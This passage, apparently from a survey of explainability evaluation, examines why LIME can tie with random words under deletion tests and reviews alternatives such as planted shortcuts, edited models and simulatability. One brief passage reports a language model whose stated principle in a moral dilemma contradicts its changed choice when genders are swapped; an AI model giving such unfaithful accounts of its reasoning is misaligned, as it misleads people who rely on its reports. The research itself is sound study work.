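The toy classifier that looks for "excellent" or "superb" shows the effect of this mismatch. Suppose a version of LIME keeps each word half the time and ignores how close each sample is to the original text. When "excellent" is present, the output is always 1. When it is missing, the output is 1 only if "superb" remains, which happens half the time. The difference is 0.5, so LIME gives each of the two words a score of 0.5 and all the others 0.

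| Words present | Classifier's output | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only "excellent" | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only "superb" | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

This is the best linear fit to the four cases, and it ranks the right two words first. But deleting "excellent" only takes us from the first row to the third, so this correct ranking scores 0 at K = 1 and gets the maximum score only at K = 2.

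With the default weights, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give the two words about 0.35 each in a ten-word review, because samples with few deletions count for more and usually still contain the other word. Such changes can alter the ranking. In the earlier example, having either word adds 0.40 to the probability and "charming" adds 0.15. Without the closeness weights, LIME gives "excellent" 0.20 and "charming" 0.15. With them, "excellent" falls to 0.14 and "charming" stays at 0.15. Both versions are correct averages over their own sets of samples, but the first scores 0 at K = 1 and 0.40 at K = 2, while the second scores 0.15 at both.

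LIME can even score worse than a random choice of words without making an estimation error. Suppose a ten-word review contains a five-word phrase that raises the output by 0.7, but only if all five words are present, and "charming" adds 0.3 separately. Random deletions usually break the phrase, so few of LIME's samples show its effect. At the default settings, LIME gives "charming" about 0.27 and each word of the phrase about 0.15. Deleting "charming", the top-ranked word, lowers the output by 0.3, while deleting a random word lowers it by 0.38 on average, because half the words belong to the phrase and deleting any of them removes its full effect.

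This is a bad explanation for a user who wants to know which single word the full prediction depends on, because LIME is the wrong method for that question. Running it with more samples wouldn't help.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a general version of this in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that LIME, Kernel SHAP, word omission and five other methods all fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near an input, and differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. Unless the model itself is as simple as the formula, an explanation that fits one set of altered inputs well fits some other set badly. For the "excellent or superb" classifier, any linear formula is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of the four rows of the table. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile unless one first specifies which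 altered inputs it should describe.

### Why LIME can also score too well

LIME's resemblance to a deletion test can also raise its score. LIME learns from the model's responses to text with words deleted, and the test uses the same kind of text. If the model responds oddly to broken sentences, LIME's attributions will reflect that and score higher as a result.

Han and colleagues found that which methods did best depended on how they altered the features. One model was a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features, such as economic and health figures. They altered the features that each method ranked *lowest*, so a better method should produce a smaller change in the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the tabular equivalent of word omission were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and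 SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. They found the same pattern when they altered the top-ranked features, and on a second dataset, which was about home loans.

As in Picard and colleagues' linear example, setting features to zero favours methods whose scores include the feature's value, as LIME's do, and adding noise favours gradients, so neither group of methods was wrong. A win for LIME on a deletion test is therefore partly due to the use of deletion, and a loss on a test with another replacement rule may only mean that the rule suits a different method.

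### Is the highest-scoring explanation the most faithful?

Zhou and Shah argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measured faithfulness, nobody would need LIME, because a tester could search for the ranking with the best scores and use that as the explanation. The beam search they discuss beat LIME on both comprehensiveness (0.740 to 0.682) and sufficiency (0.020 to 0.033, where lower is better). Its simplest version took 0.38 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 4.75.

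An explanation designed to maximise a score might do badly on everything else, so Zhou and Shah tried other scores. Flipping the label took deleting 25.2% of the words with the search's ranking, compared with 28.1% with LIME's and 72.3% with a random one. Deleting only the top word flipped the label very slightly more often with LIME. They also scrambled the rankings with increasing amounts of noise, reasoning that the score of a ranking built on flukes would collapse. The search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than LIME's but stayed higher.

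These checks all use deletion, so they can't rule out a weakness shared by all deletion scores. An experiment by Zhou and Shah is more informative. They randomised the labels of film-review sentences and planted text that predicted the new labels. A model trained on this data can predict the labels only by using that text, so they knew which words an explanation should rank first. The table shows the share of those words that each method found when the planted text appeared in both classes and when it appeared in only one.

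| Planted text | LIME | Search | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| One word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| A sentence, both classes | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| A sentence, one class | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Swapped common words, both classes | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Swapped common words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

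The search beat LIME in one row, lost in two and tied in three. Its better deletion scores did not make it better at finding what the models used. It won only where finding the planted sentence is the same task as finding the words whose removal changes the answer most.

The gradient column bears more directly on weak scores. On the ordinary film-review classifier, plain gradients had a comprehensiveness of only 0.327, less than half of LIME's. Yet they found planted sentences about as well as LIME when these appeared in both classes. They did far worse on single words that appeared in one class. A low ablation score was therefore a warning worth following up, but it didn't show that the method would miss the evidence. (The planted-text results come from different models, trained on the altered data, so the comparison is indirect.)

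Zhou and Shah also observe that anyone can turn an explanation method into a metric by scoring other explanations on how closely they match its output. LIME would come first on a metric that measured distance from LIME, so coming first matters only if there is an independent reason to care about the metric.

Scores also depend on how the model handles fragments, which people don't see when they use it on ordinary text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by adding a detector to a film-review classifier. The detector identifies whether the input is a whole review, only the top 10% of words, or a review with those words removed. The classifier's predictions on whole reviews stay the same, but when the top words are removed, its confidence in the prediction it made for the whole review drops to almost zero.

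Adding the detector raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.38 to 0.82, and that of random words from 0.01 to 0.65. Random words on the modified classifier therefore scored higher than LIME on the original, even though the two classifiers gave the same answer for every whole review. Few developers would build such a detector, but accidents of training can have a similar effect, as in Hase and colleagues' example of the mask token.

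Hsia and colleagues also report a low score that is more likely due to the model than to LIME. LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.09 on a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The classifier's F1 score on that dataset was 58.4, compared with 92.4 on film reviews, so it had learned little that LIME could find.

### Too few samples and poor fits

The faults so far come from the test or from a mismatch between the test and LIME, but LIME also has faults of its own. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that LIME's fitting procedure has sources of uncertainty. The simplest is random sampling, which makes two runs on the same text give different scores.

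If each word is kept half the time, the standard error of a score is roughly

2 × (typical error of the linear formula) ÷ √(number of samples)

In the "excellent or superb" example, the formula is always wrong by 0.25. With 5,000 samples, the standard error is 0.007, and LIME would almost always put two words in the right order if their true scores differed by 0.05. In the ChatGPT experiment on film reviews, LIME averaged 183 queries per sentence, which raises the standard error to 0.037, and it would order the same two words correctly only about five times in six. When a sentence has a dozen or more words of similar importance, some of the top K will often be wrong.

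Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge as the number of samples grows, but the number of samples their theorem requires rises with the ninth power of the number of different words in the text. Doubling the number of different words would multiply the required samples by 512. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME needs far fewer samples in practice. In their experiments on a restaurant review with 35 different words, 100 runs of 5,000 samples each gave scores close to the theoretical values.

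Repeating LIME with new samples shows whether it used too few. If the top-K list changes from run to run, a weak ablation score is little evidence of what LIME would find with more samples. If the list is stable, more samples are unlikely to help.

The linear formula may also describe the model badly. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula explains. Han and colleagues note that implementations of LIME don't seem to hold back any samples for checking the fit, so the formula may match the samples it was fitted to better than new ones. The tester can instead calculate R² on a few hundred fresh samples.

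LIME can rank words correctly even when R² is low. In the "excellent or superb" example, R² is only 0.67 even with unlimited samples, yet LIME still finds the right two words. A low R² does show that the words interact, or that the model is erratic on text with words missing, so adding up LIME's scores won't predict the effect of removing several words.

### Models that only answer yes or no

Mardaoui and Garreau explain that LIME uses the probability of a class, even when the task is classification. If a language model returns only the word "positive" or "negative", LIME has to fit ones and zeros instead.

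If none of the deletions changes the answer, every sample is labelled 1 and every word gets a score of zero. LIME's ranking is then arbitrary and should perform about as well as randomly chosen words. If 2% of 183 samples change the answer, LIME has to estimate every word's importance from about four changed answers. ChatGPT's rounded confidence scores caused a milder form of this problem.

Sampling the language model's answers randomly also helps, but it makes each answer noisy. When the probability is near one half, the standard error of a LIME score is about 0.07 with 183 samples and 0.014 with 5,000. Before concluding that LIME is responsible for a tie, the tester should count how many of LIME's samples produced a different answer from the one the model gave for the original text.

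### Broken sentences

Off-distribution inputs are a problem for LIME itself, since most of its samples are not sentences anyone would write. Hsia and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses this weakness to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME. A deletion test doesn't guard against this because it also relies on broken text.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to repair LIME with a language model. For each sample, they choose which words to keep, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces the rest to make a fluent sentence. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's answer, and half to push it towards another. LIME's regression then runs on just 20 of these sentences.

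They tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 each from film reviews, hateful and offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. Their main score measures agreement with the words people marked as important. It is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Texts | LIME | LIME-LLM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
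| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 | 0.540 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as gains in the fidelity of explanations, but the score measures plausibility, and they ran no ablation test. Plausibility and fidelity can be unrelated. *ICE* compared the overlap between attributions and human markings with win rates against random words, and every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value across about 400 sentence pairs for each of three language models.

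The plausibility of LIME-LLM's explanations may also come from Claude. The method tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and Claude writes their replacements. An explanation built this way comes partly from Claude, and it could agree with people because of what Claude has learned about film reviews, whatever the classifier does. The method also uses 20 samples, which is few for a regression with a dozen or more unknown scores.

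LIME's results in this table look suspicious. Random rankings would score about 0.5, so LIME's 0.255 on the ungrammatical sentences means that it consistently ranked the marked words low. Reversing its rankings would give 0.745 on those sentences and 0.664 on the hateful and offensive posts, both better than LIME-LLM. This could happen if LIME had explained the same class for every text, such as "grammatical" or "normal", instead of the class the classifier predicted. The film reviews were split evenly between positive and negative, so the same error would give an average of about 0.5 there, which matches LIME's score. The figures can't prove this explanation, but a score so far below chance is a good reason to check which class LIME was explaining.

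Fluent replacements could still improve on deletion. Checking this would require an ablation test of LIME-LLM's explanations, preferably with more than one replacement rule, because a test that used only deletion would favour ordinary LIME.

LIME's scores also depend on the token that replaces a missing word. Lopardo and colleagues derived the scores for a simple attention network when LIME replaces words with an "unknown" token. A word's score is close to zero if the network treats the word much like that token, even if the word contributes a lot to the output. Deleting the word instead of replacing it could then have a large effect despite the low score.

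### The choice of segments

For images, LIME can't treat each pixel as a feature, so it divides the image into segments and hides them at random. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much this division matters. They trained a network on scanned documents of 16 kinds and used LIME to explain its answers on invoices, budgets and forms, changing only the segments. They compared segments from Quickshift and SLIC, standard methods that group similar neighbouring pixels, with segments that follow the layout of the page.

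| Segments | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift patches | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC patches | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes plus one background segment | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

(Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs. The deletion score is the area under the curve as the top segments disappear, and the insertion score is the area as they return to a blank image.)

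The choice of segments strongly affected every column. LIME's rankings of Quickshift patches barely agreed from one run to the next, probably because smaller, more numerous segments need more samples. In the study, agreement generally rose with the number of samples and fell with the number of segments.

The deletion score would not have shown this, because Quickshift had the second-best deletion score of the nine kinds of segment in the study, despite having the least stable rankings and the worst insertion score. The kind with the best R² had the worst deletion score. Across all nine, the rank correlation between a good fit and a good deletion score was about −0.2. Nine cases are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support substituting one measure for the other. Deletion scores are also hard to compare between kinds of segment, because removing a large segment hides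 more of the page than removing a small one.

A bad choice of segments can hide the real reason for a classifier's answer. Earlier work found that classifiers trained on these documents often rely on printed identification codes that correlate with certain classes. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents. LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when the segments were boxes around text. With SLIC patches as segments, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. SLIC patches tend to merge a small code with the blank paper around it.

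These 15 cases rest on LIME's own ranking, so covering the codes and rerunning the network would help confirm them. If the codes do matter, LIME could score poorly in an ablation test on the SLIC version even though it could have found them with a different division of the image. Text has the same problem on a smaller scale. A tester who sees weak scores for single words in a long document can rerun LIME with phrases or sentences as the features, and use the same units for every rival explanation.

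### What to conclude from a tie

LIME does not usually tie with random features when a model depends on a few features, and it clearly beat them on the freight data. When it does tie, repeated runs and a fit on fresh samples take the least work to check, because they need no explanations from another source. The next check is a larger K, which can reveal evidence that several words share. The table applies only if the tester has enough inputs to show that the scores are equivalent and has compared lists of equal length.

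| LIME ties with | What follows | What does not follow | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | At this K and with this replacement rule, the test gives no evidence that LIME found words that matter more than others | That LIME's scores are wrong, or that the model ignores the text | Repeat LIME. If the lists change, use more samples. If they are stable, check R² on fresh samples and try a larger K. If the model returns only labels, count how many samples changed the answer. |
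| Another model's list | The test gives no evidence that LIME's list is specific to this model | That LIME failed to explain this model, since both models may use the same words | Repeat LIME to rule out noise, then test inputs on which the two models rely on different words and swap the lists in both directions. Try a larger K if the top words are the same. |
| A self-generated list | LIME's extra queries brought no measurable benefit on this test | That the model has insight into itself, or that LIME's list is only a plausible guess | Run LIME with more samples and check its fit. Then try a larger K, and delete both lists together to see whether each contains separate evidence. |

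## Which other tests can separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones?

Further checks on LIME can help explain a tie, but they can't show which words belong on the list. In the most convincing alternatives to ablation, the tester builds a model for which they know the right words in advance, as Zhou and Shah did with planted text. These tests separate LIME from random choice by a wide margin. Tests of explanations written as sentences do much worse, and many pick the right explanation about as often as a coin toss would.

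### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, taught classifiers to rely on nonsense words, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those words first:

1. They copied some of the training texts, inserted made-up tokens, and set each copy's label by a rule about the tokens. The copies made the training set 20% larger.
2. They trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
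3. They tested both models on new texts that all contained the shortcut.
4. They computed attributions on the first model and counted how many of the shortcut tokens came at the top.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a blog post about the same work, gives an example with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" belongs to class 0 because "zeroa" comes first. A review with only one of the tokens keeps its original label.

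Step 3 establishes the right answer. The models trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, so they had learned the rule. The other models labelled 50% correctly, so nothing else in those texts predicts the label. However, in about half of the texts, the ordinary words support the same label as the shortcut, and the model might be using both. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

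They planted three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counts only if a second one is present, and an ordered pair like the one above. They used film-review sentences, full-length reviews and Wikipedia comments, with BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The table shows the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the three datasets.

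| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

(These are the results for LIME with 3,000 samples and an "unknown" token in place of missing words. Integrated gradients used a mask or "unknown" token as its starting point.)

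Random rankings scored at most 0.10 on any dataset, so every method easily beat chance. The test also separates the methods from one another, which a comparison with random words often can't do. Scoring the attributions doesn't involve deleting anything, so LIME doesn't score higher just because it resembles the test. In Zhou and Shah's ablation test, plain gradients scored less than half as well as LIME. In this test, gradient size did as well as LIME on single tokens in BERT and much better on pairs, though the two studies used different models and data.

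LIME nearly always found a single token but missed about a quarter of the tokens in pairs, and it could rank the missed ones very low. On full-length reviews classified by BERT, it ranked 77% of the in-context tokens at the top, but a reader would have had to go down 97 places on average to find both tokens in a pair.

LIME's scores also depended on its settings. For ordered pairs in the Wikipedia comments, its score on BERT was 0.51 with 100 samples, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.78 with 3,000. For in-context tokens in the film-review sentences, it was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the "unknown" token and 0.62 when it used BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's training on the task included the "unknown" token but not the mask token. A tester could use a planted shortcut to find settings like these before attributing a weak ablation score to LIME itself.

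Comparing the attributions for two models that differ only in whether they learned the shortcut could also show whether an attribution is specific to one model, but Bastings and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

Nonsense tokens would be a bad choice for testing self-generated explanations, because any reader asked which words stand out in that review might say "zeroa". A fairer test would plant a shortcut that uses ordinary words. This works as long as the training data contains no counterexamples. For example, if "not" is supposed to signal a negative review, no positive review can contain it.

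### From planted shortcuts to ordinary models

Results don't carry over reliably even from one planted-shortcut test to another. On film-review sentences, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut when it explained the LSTM, but only 29% when it explained BERT. With the LSTM on full-length reviews, it found every single-token shortcut but only 35% of the in-context ones. These figures come from one training run per model, on yes/no classification in English.

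An ordinary model may also rely on a dozen words in a review that each shift the probability a little, whereas a planted rule determines the label by itself. A method that finds "zeroa" every time could still rank those dozen words incorrectly.

A test with planted shortcuts is easier to defend if it's only used to choose a method for finding similar shortcuts. Some real classifiers rely on simple rules. Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of the text when it contained a pattern such as "3 out of 10". A developer who suspects a shortcut like this can plant a similar one in the same type of model and see which attribution method finds it. Filippova and Ebert recommend repeating the test for shortcuts that aren't words, such as those based on syntax.

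The reliance can also be partial. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes an experiment with 11 classifiers, each trained with a coloured block (one colour per class) added to a different share of the training images, from 0 to 100%. As the block becomes more common, the classifiers rely on it more and on the real content of the images less, so attributions to the real content should shrink. The experiment checks whether an attribution method tracks this gradual change. But the score is a correlation across classifiers, so a method that always doubled the correct attribution to the real content could still get a perfect score.

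### Models with known weights

For a linear model, the tester can calculate each feature's contribution from the formula. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models* (Menevse, Raza and colleagues, 2027) used these contributions to compare LIME with explanations written by language models. The language models were given examples in the prompt and explained a separate model of tabular data, so these are other-model explanations.

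The language models didn't consistently recover the true contributions. They did about as well as LIME when the prompt contained few examples, but their performance levelled off or fell as the number of examples grew. If the models had been working out the formula from the examples, more examples should have helped.

Menevse and colleagues rightly call their benchmark a sanity check. A method that can't explain a linear model has a serious problem. But LIME works by fitting a linear formula, so a linear model is the easiest case for it, and success there doesn't show how LIME would handle the "excellent or superb" classifier.

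Even in a linear model, the correct contributions depend on the reference point the tester chooses. In the 3a + b example, where a = 1 and b = 5, b contributes 5 and a contributes 3 if the tester measures from zero. If the tester measures from average values of a = 0 and b = 4.5, b contributes only 0.5 and a still contributes 3.

When the model isn't linear but its input has only a few fields, the tester can measure the effect of every field instead of relying on a formula. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) does this for language models that explained their own outputs by citing their top three factors from a fixed list of field names. The researchers measured how necessary each field was to the output, and how often the output stayed the same when they kept that field and removed the other changeable information. They also checked whether any field the model left out scored higher than the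 weakest one it cited.

The cited factors contained useful information, but how well their order matched the measurements varied between models and uses. The top three were not reliably the three strongest fields by either measure. This is still an ablation test, so the choice of replacement and interactions between fields can affect the results. Its advantage is that the tester compares the list with every field the model left out, a much harder standard than a random list.

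### Same answer, different reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, tests faithfulness metrics by editing what a language model treats as fact. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked "Is Paris the capital of France?" The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

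A good metric should score the Berlin explanation above the London one when applied to the first copy. The metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does so. Chan and colleagues had used random scores as the unfaithful explanations, but random text wouldn't work here because it isn't a coherent explanation.

Such pairs also show the limits of a common assumption in faithfulness testing. *From Plausible to Actionable* quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's version, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Agreement on one question isn't enough to show that two models reason the same way.

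The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Fact-checking** uses questions like the one about Paris.
- **Analogy** asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. In the other copy, France has a different capital, so the model can only use the fact that both are cities in those countries.
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two. It is still two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
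- **Multi-hop reasoning** changes one fact in a question that takes several steps to answer, without changing the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava usually made the edits by putting the new fact in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves to mention that fact. The table shows how often each of five metrics ranked the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one when the model read the explanation before answering. Each cell gives the figure for Qwen 2.5 7B first, then the one for Gemma 2 9B.

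| What the metric does to the explanation | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it short | 75.2% / 41.6% | 50.1% / 30.0% | 46.8% / 28.6% | 49.0% / 46.5% |
| Replaces it with dots | 82.4% / 28.0% | 55.4% / 55.1% | 43.2% / 26.6% | 51.5% / 47.0% |
| Adds mistakes | 49.3% / 40.5% | 58.0% / 59.9% | 57.9% / 41.7% | 44.0% / 55.0% |
| Paraphrases it | 56.1% / 56.3% | 56.1% / 50.9% | 60.9% / 58.1% | 51.0% / 53.5% |
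| Compares its SHAP values with the answer's | 55.9% / 59.8% | 31.8% / 93.9% | 53.9% / 50.6% | 49.0% / 54.0% |

(Paraphrasing should leave the answer unchanged if the explanation is faithful. The first three changes should alter it.)

Most of the scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Paraphrasing is the most consistent test, scoring above 50% in all eight cases, but the difference is significant in only five and never exceeds 11 points. Replacing the explanation with dots gives the best result on fact-checking for Qwen and the worst for Gemma, where it usually scores the false explanation higher. The multi-hop reasoning results are less informative because, with only 200 questions, a score must reach about 57% to be distinguishable from chance.

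The 93.9% score on the analogy task is unreliable because the edits there often failed, and when an edit fails, the tester no longer knows which explanation is right. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogies, probably because those edits contradicted very well-known facts. The fact-checking results are therefore the fairest, and they still differ sharply between the two models.

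Two other metrics scored close to zero, mainly because they give yes/no results and a tie counts as a miss, as with Chan and colleagues' label flips. Making the dots metric yes/no lowered its score from 82.4% to 0.8%.

One of these two metrics was a simple form of simulatability, in which another model predicts only the original answer. It scored between 0.5% and 7.7%. In the Paris example, it could hardly have separated the two explanations, since both begin with "No". A related question, such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?", would work much better. Someone who had read the Berlin explanation would expect the model to say yes, but only the first copy would do so.

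None of these scores applies directly to top-K lists. Both copies of the model read the same question, and a list such as "Paris, capital, France" doesn't include the fact on which the copies differ.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues do test explanations with related questions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease, and explains its answer.
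2. The researchers find another real record that differs in one or two fields, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts what the first model will say about the new record. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

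gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

Using real records avoids the main weakness of deletion, since the model never receives a damaged input. Mayne and colleagues drew 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, for gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

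Any sensible discussion of heart disease could produce these gains, so the result of swapping explanations between model families is more important. The table gives each family's figures, using only predictors from outside the two families involved.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1–3.8) |
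| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9–2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5–5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8–3.6) |

The test separates the two sources in every family, but the other models' explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of an explanation's value therefore came from information that a different model could also supply. Without the swap, one could easily have credited the whole gain to self-knowledge.

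Some of the remaining difference could come from a model having access to its own reasoning when it writes an explanation. But the Gemma models, which don't produce separate reasoning, still had a small advantage. Li and colleagues' explainers also predicted their own model best, but they needed training on thousands of ablation results, while these explanations came from ordinary prompts.

The swap doesn't fully meet the requirement for explanations known to differ in faithfulness, because nobody has independently shown that a model's own explanation is the more faithful one. A stronger test would use models with a planted rule, such as one about age, and check whether explanations that mention the rule score higher than equally sensible ones that don't.

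Despite the average gain, some explanations were very bad. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after seeing between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

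Faithful explanations can't reach a gain of 100% if the model's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always gave each model's most likely answer would reach only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains, 35.6% and 34.9%, were far below these limits, so this variation explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

### Attributions put into words

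*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applies a similar test to attributions as well as self-generated explanations. In it, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth had three language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They used MExGen to find the sentence or word that mattered most to each answer, and put it into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same passage.

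The table shows how many percentage points each explanation of Llama 3's answers added to the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions. Hong and Roth repeated most of the test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor.

| Explanation | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Random sentence | 4.5 | – |
| Top-ranked word | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
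| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 17.9 |

With GPT-5 mini, the test clearly separates the top-ranked sentence from a random one. But the prompts didn't include the passage, so quoting a sentence gave the predictor part of the text it needed to answer the next question, while quoting a single word gave it almost nothing. The large gap between sentences and words may therefore reflect how much of the passage each explanation revealed more than how well it described the model.

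The comparison with random sentences controls for the amount of text, but not for its usefulness. Sentences that answer one question may be more likely to help with another, because the people who wrote the questions probably often used the same informative sentences. A better control would be a sentence chosen without the model, such as the one sharing the most words with the original question. Showing the predictor the whole passage would also help.

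A second experiment somewhat supports this concern. Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each of the larger ones, with or without their explanations as extra training material. The small model could read the passage but received no explanation during testing. Adding attributions to its training changed its exact-match score by at most one point, while adding Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points.

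Hong and Roth also swapped the reasoning between models. Each model's own reasoning was the best guide to its answers, but reasoning from the other two gave 87% to 94% of the improvement on average. This is close to the share in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different questions and selected them differently.

This test is of little use for lists of single words. Llama 3's top word didn't help the predictor, and neither did a random one, so two word lists could tie even if one were more faithful. Giving the predictor the top three words instead of one made little difference.

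### Sufficient for which inputs?

An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the output. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves that the same explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation.

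The explanation "The review calls the cast wonderful" is enough to predict the classifier's output in a collection where the classifier labels every such review positive. In another collection, half of the reviews that praise the cast also complain about the plot, and the classifier labels those negative. The same explanation is no longer enough to predict the output there, although the classifier hasn't changed.

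For a top-K list, the natural collection is all the inputs that contain the chosen words. An explanation in sentences doesn't define one so clearly, so Nguyen and colleagues propose that the model should supply it. The slides by Nguyen and colleagues set out the method, which they call self-consistent sufficiency:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. It receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
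3. It answers the original question's task for each of these inputs.
4. The tester compares the new outputs with the original one. The closer they are, the more sufficient the explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the explanations were generally insufficient, even though the test should favour the model, which writes both the explanation and the inputs. Sufficiency correlated only weakly with model size and accuracy. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier abstract, described the scores as uncorrelated with both.

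The researchers report that their scores agreed with tests that plant a specific hint or bias, where such tests were possible. This agreement is the best evidence that the method can separate explanations known to differ. But a low score could mean that the model was bad at writing inputs to fit its explanation. A high score could come from an explanation that repeats the whole input, or from one that just states the answer, which leads the model to write inputs with that answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a study of 75 models, examines the related trade-off between concise and comprehensive explanations, and how far people can game the metrics that score them.

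The theorem also helps explain why ordinary sufficiency scores change with the replacement rule. Deleting the other words tests a list on one altered review, while replacing them with text from other reviews tests it on many. A claim that LIME's top K words are sufficient is therefore incomplete until the tester says which inputs it covers.
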